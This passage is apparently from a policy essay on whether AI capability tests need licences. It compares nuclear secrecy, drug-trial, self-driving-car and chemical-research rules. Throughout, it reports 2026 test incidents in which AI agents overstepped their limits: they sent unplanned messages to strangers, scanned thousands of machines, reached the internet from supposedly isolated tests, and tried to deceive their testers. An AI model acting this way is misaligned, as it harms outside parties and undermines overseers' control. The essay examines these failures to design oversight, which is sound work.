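Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of that department responsible for the American nuclear stockpile. NNSA staff began questioning Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment.

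After a year of these tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It had written the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic then built a classifier that uses these signs to label conversations as they happen. The two sides checked the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts, so they didn't have to share the agency's secrets or users' conversations with each other.

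The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons, raised no false alarms, and was right 96.2% of the time. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, a far higher share than in real use. Suppose that one real conversation in 100,000 is about building a weapon, and that the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. It would then raise about 100 false alarms for every real case, and a test of a few hundred prompts could easily miss an error rate that low. Anthropic saw some false alarms after it started using the classifier. They came from people discussing events in the Middle East, and were cleared when flagged conversations were reviewed a second time, together.

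Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn. For chemical weapons, Anthropic published the scale its experts used to rate Claude Mythos 5.1, and reported that two of three chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert while the third gave it a zero, so readers can at least ask why they disagreed. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic divided its biological results into nine subsections but gave radiological and nuclear risks a single section. It had explained in its 2025 report on Claude 4 that it ran no nuclear tests itself and received only high-level results from the NNSA. This secrecy is probably right, because a good test of bomb-design knowledge would be useful to the wrong people, but it means outsiders have to trust both the agency and the company.

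The arrangement also depends on good relations between the government and the company, because a political dispute can end a test that only one agency can lawfully run. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over its safeguards (AP, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The Department of Energy began reviewing all its contracts with the company and its uses of Claude (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). In May Anthropic renegotiated its testing agreement with the Commerce Department's centre, but that centre works mainly on cyber, biological and chemical risks (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*).

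### How a new drug first reaches a person

American drug law both requires testing and regulates it. A company can't sell a new drug until controlled trials have shown that it is safe and effective. Federal law also generally forbids shipping an unapproved drug across state lines, so the company needs a conditional exemption from that ban before it can begin trials. The EU's AI Act also exempts testing before release, but it attaches no comparable conditions to laboratory tests.

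Before a company gives a new arthritis antibody to people for the first time, it files an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application includes the results of animal tests, details of how the company makes the drug, the doctors' qualifications and a plan for the trial. The company then waits 30 days. If the FDA sees an unreasonable risk, it can stop the trial from starting by imposing a "clinical hold". If the FDA doesn't object, the company can go ahead without formal approval. The proposed NSA review of AI models would also let a company go ahead by default, but it would license a model's release rather than the tests before it.

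An ethics committee, called an institutional review board, must also approve the plan. The board has at least five members, including one from outside the institution. It checks that the risks are reasonable and that volunteers will understand them before they agree to take part.

Trials expose more people to the drug as evidence about it accumulates. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people and looks mainly at safety and dosage. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works, in up to a few hundred patients, and Phase 3 may involve several thousand. For each new study under the same application, the company sends the FDA the new plan and can start once the ethics committee has approved it, without waiting another 30 days.

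If the drug is suspected of causing an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction, the company must tell the FDA within seven days. For other serious and unexpected reactions, it has 15 days. Many trials also set limits in advance, such as stopping all dosing after a certain number of severe reactions. If the company concludes that the drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk, it must end the trials within five working days. The FDA can impose a hold at any time, and the company then needs the FDA's agreement to resume. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could not have restarted its cyber tests on 7 July without a regulator's agreement.

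The drug trial rules don't apply to a hacking test, because they cover products intended to treat disease or affect the body. If an AI model designs a drug, the usual rules apply when someone first wants to give it to a person. The federal rules on research with human subjects come a little closer to covering AI tests. A federally funded university would probably need ethics approval for an experiment in which an agent wrote to strangers so that researchers could study their replies. But those rules mainly cover federally supported research, and nobody would have thought to seek approval for the messages that Mythos 5 sent to programmers in AISI's test, because AISI hadn't planned for it to send any.

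### Six volunteers in one morning

On 13 March 2006 a clinic at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave a new antibody called TGN1412 to six men, the first people to receive it, and a placebo to two other volunteers. The dose was one five-hundredth of an amount that monkeys had tolerated. Staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart, so they had treated nearly everyone by the time the first symptoms appeared, roughly an hour after the first infusion. The drug had set off a violent immune reaction. All six men who received it ended up in intensive care with failing organs, but they survived.

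The British regulator and an ethics committee had both approved the trial. Investigators found no error in the manufacture or dosing that explained the reaction. The animal tests had been misleading, and researchers later traced the likely reason to a difference between human and monkey immune cells. But the short interval between infusions was a choice, and because of it six men fell seriously ill instead of one.

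The arithmetic is simple. If a tester starts a new exposure every *d* minutes and harm takes *T* minutes to show, the number of exposures that begin before anyone can react is about

1 + *T*/*d*

With infusions ten minutes apart and symptoms appearing after an hour, seven people would have received an infusion by the time the first showed symptoms. If the staff had waited a day between volunteers, only one person would have.

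An expert group appointed by the British government recommended giving a high-risk new drug to one person first and watching for a reaction before treating the next. It also recommended basing the starting dose on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in humans, rather than mainly on the largest amount that seemed safe in animals. European regulators adopted similar guidance in 2007. After a volunteer died in a French trial in 2016, they extended it to cover staggered dosing in later groups.

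AI evaluators could easily copy this. In AISI's July test, the unsanctioned activity went on for about three days before an alert. If an evaluator started one run an hour, a delay that long would let 73 runs begin before anyone noticed a problem. The evaluator could instead start a single run, read its full record, and only then start the rest. Staggering works less well if the harm depends on agents meeting one another, as it partly did at OpenAI, because a lone agent may behave well. The evaluator would then have to enlarge the group in steps, much as a drug company raises the dose.

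### California's permits for self-driving cars

California licenses the testing of self-driving cars separately from their use by the public. Under the rules that applied in 2023, a company needed one permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test with a trained safety driver, another to test with nobody at the wheel, and a third to offer the cars for public use. The company needed at least $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee, and for driverless tests it also needed a communication link to a remote operator and a plan with instructions for police and firefighters on how to deal with the car. The state's utilities commission decided whether the company could carry paying passengers.

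The rules apply only on public roads. A company can test on a private track without a permit, because usually only its own staff and visitors are at risk there. On public roads, it had ten days to report any collision that caused injury or property damage. It also had to report every year how often the automated system had disengaged because it failed or because safety required a person to take over. In 2025 the DMV also proposed requiring a company to complete a minimum number of test miles at one stage before moving to the next.

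The hardest case for this system involved Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public use, but left in place its permit to test with a safety driver. A regulator that issues separate permits for each stage can move a company back to an earlier stage without shutting it down. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026 was much cruder, and led the company to switch off two models for everyone.

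The DMV also accused Cruise of withholding information by first showing officials a video that ended before the car dragged the woman. Cruise replied that it had played the whole recording. Lawyers hired by the company later found that its staff had tried to do so over a poor connection and had not pointed out the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted sending a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. A month later General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business.

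The case is both a model and a warning for AI. The DMV could investigate because there was a victim and a street full of witnesses, but it still needed the company's recording to learn what the car had done. There may be no witnesses when an AI agent breaks into a computer system, so a permit for an AI test would need to require the company to keep complete records and hand them over without being asked. California's definition covers vehicles, so the DMV could regulate a frontier model driving a car on a public road, but not an agent that attacked a website.

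### Small quantities of new chemicals

Under American chemicals law, by contrast, most research can go ahead without permission. The Toxic Substances Control Act normally requires a company that wants to manufacture a new chemical to notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days beforehand, and the agency assesses the risk before production can begin. But a company can make small quantities solely for research and development without filing that notice.

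Under the exemption, a "technically qualified individual" must supervise the work, meaning someone who has the education and experience to understand the risks and who is responsible for safety. The company must keep records and warn the people involved about any health risks it has reason to suspect. If it obtains information showing that the chemical poses a substantial risk, it must promptly tell the agency. A "small" quantity is one no larger than the research reasonably needs, with no fixed limit in kilograms.

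This arrangement makes sense because chemists create huge numbers of new compounds, most of which never leave the laboratory. Reviewing each one would delay a lot of harmless work and leave officials less time for the few that reach a factory. Most AI tests are probably harmless too. A researcher who asks a model a thousand questions about chemistry, or runs an agent on an isolated laptop, is unlikely to harm a stranger.

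It is hard to decide what counts as a small quantity of software. A gram of a new solvent stays a gram, but one agent with an internet connection can scan thousands of machines, as Anthropic's research model did. A limit on what the agent can reach would therefore work better than a limit on computing power or the number of runs. A test might count as small if the agent has no connection to systems outside the tester's control, holds no credentials that work elsewhere, and is supervised by someone who can stop it.

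### Where the existing definitions reach an AI test

| Regime | Who gives permission | What triggers the rule | Could it cover an AI test today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 test-ban treaty | Nobody, since it is a ban and not yet in force | A nuclear explosion | No |
| Nuclear secrecy | Department of Energy | Questions or answers that contain Restricted Data | Yes, for tests of weapons knowledge |
| Drug trials | FDA, by not objecting, and an ethics committee | Giving an unapproved drug to a person | Only if the test involves giving someone a drug |
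| California vehicle testing | DMV | Driving an automated vehicle on a public road | Yes, if the AI system drives the vehicle |
| US chemicals law | Nobody, if the research meets the conditions | Manufacturing a new chemical | Only for a compound that someone makes during the test |

Officials can use these laws now only where the definitions fit, and no definition in the table covers the tests that caused trouble in 2026. In each of those tests, an agent entered or attacked someone's computer or tried to deceive the people who ran it. A hacking agent is not an "autonomous vehicle", for example, so a prosecutor could not apply the self-driving car rules to it.

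The secrecy law, which reaches furthest, was also not designed to protect outsiders from an agent. It would bar an uncleared person from reading a bomb design, but it does not limit what else an agent might do during the test. A legislature could still borrow from all these regimes, but it would have to write its own definition of the activity it wanted to license and then decide whether to treat that activity more like a drug trial or more like a gram of solvent.

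### The case for a licence

The main argument for licensing is that a test can endanger people who didn't choose to run it. A volunteer in a drug trial signs a consent form, but nobody asked Hugging Face or the GitHub maintainer in AISI's test for their consent. Negligence law might compensate victims afterwards, but a permit requires someone to consider their interests before the test. It can also require insurance, as California does, so that a small evaluator can pay for any damage.

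A licence also leaves the decision to restart testing with people who have less stake in it than staff trying to finish a benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the public should have verifiable evidence of AI's effects rather than having to trust institutions about them, and a permit application is a natural time to require that evidence.

A licence does not guarantee that a test is safe. The TGN1412 trial had two official approvals and still harmed its volunteers. Regulators can judge only the evidence they have, and evidence about an unfamiliar model may be as misleading as the monkey tests of that drug were. The case for licensing is less that officials can foresee harm than that they can attach conditions, such as staggered starts and a fixed stop rule, which limit the damage when everyone has misjudged the risk.

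### The cost of waiting

Delay is a serious problem in AI because models change quickly. If a developer had to test in three stages, first offline, then with limited access, then on the live internet, and wait 30 days for a separate permit at each stage, the waiting alone would take 90 days. That is about as long as some companies go between releases. Outside evaluators would suffer most, because a single 30-day wait could be several times longer than their access to a model.

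Companies could also avoid the delay by testing less, since they would need permission to look for dangerous abilities but not to train a model that has them. Drug law avoids this problem because a company that skips the trials can't sell the drug. AI law in most places has no comparable duty to test, so a licence for tests might reduce the amount of safety research without reducing the number of dangerous models. This is a strong objection to licensing tests alone, but it is much weaker if the law also requires tests before release, or if the same permit covers training runs in which agents use tools.

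Part of the delay is also avoidable. A legislature could follow the FDA's approach and have an agency review a developer's facilities, monitors and stop rules once, then let the developer start new tests after filing a plan and getting a local committee's approval. The developer would face one 30-day wait instead of three. A fixed deadline would also help, but as with the NSA bill, an overworked agency might let submissions through unread.

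Licensing powers can also serve other purposes. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute could test them, because the developers are American companies. The NSA wants access to "all" models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). There may be good security reasons for an American review, but it would delay one of the few public bodies able to check the companies' claims. A licensing law should therefore let officials refuse a test only on the grounds that the test itself is unsafe.

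### Tests that move out of sight

Uber's self-driving cars are an early example of testing that moved to avoid a permit. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in automated cars without California's test permit. The permit cost only $150, but Uber argued that it didn't need one because a person sat behind the wheel and monitored the car. California's DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber sent them to Arizona, where the governor had welcomed the company and the rules were much looser. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

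Uber's dispute with California shows that a company may leave a jurisdiction over a definition, even when the permit costs almost nothing. Its tests were still visible in Arizona, and a California permit might not have made the driver pay attention. AI developers could move more easily than Uber, since they can run a test in any data centre they can rent. They could also stay where they are and call the work debugging, training or quality control. Researchers can download open-weight models and test them at home, where a permit system would struggle to find them. Unlike a nuclear explosion, such a test would often come to light only if someone got hurt or an employee spoke up.

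Requiring a licence would give testers more reason to keep their failures secret. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all published detailed accounts of their failures in 2026, and other testers learned from them. A company that published such an account of an unlicensed test would be admitting an offence. The law could reduce the penalty for testers who report promptly, but they would still have a reason to stay silent unless it gave up on punishing unlicensed tests.

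These drawbacks are a reason to require permits for only a small number of tests. Most work could run under an exemption like the one for chemicals, and only tests of an agent with reduced safeguards and access to outside systems would need a permit. This division seems sensible in theory, with the sealed network equivalent to the private track and the internet to the public road.

However, a permit requirement that exempted isolated tests would have missed two of the summer's three main cases if the exemption depended on what the testers intended. Only AISI meant to give its agents open internet access. OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their tests were isolated, so they would have claimed the exemption in good faith. To cover them, the law would have to base the exemption on a check of the actual connections before each test. Anthropic would then have had to find the open connection before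 claiming the exemption, and OpenAI would have had to disclose that its package service could reach the internet. A developer that couldn't show such a check would need a permit.
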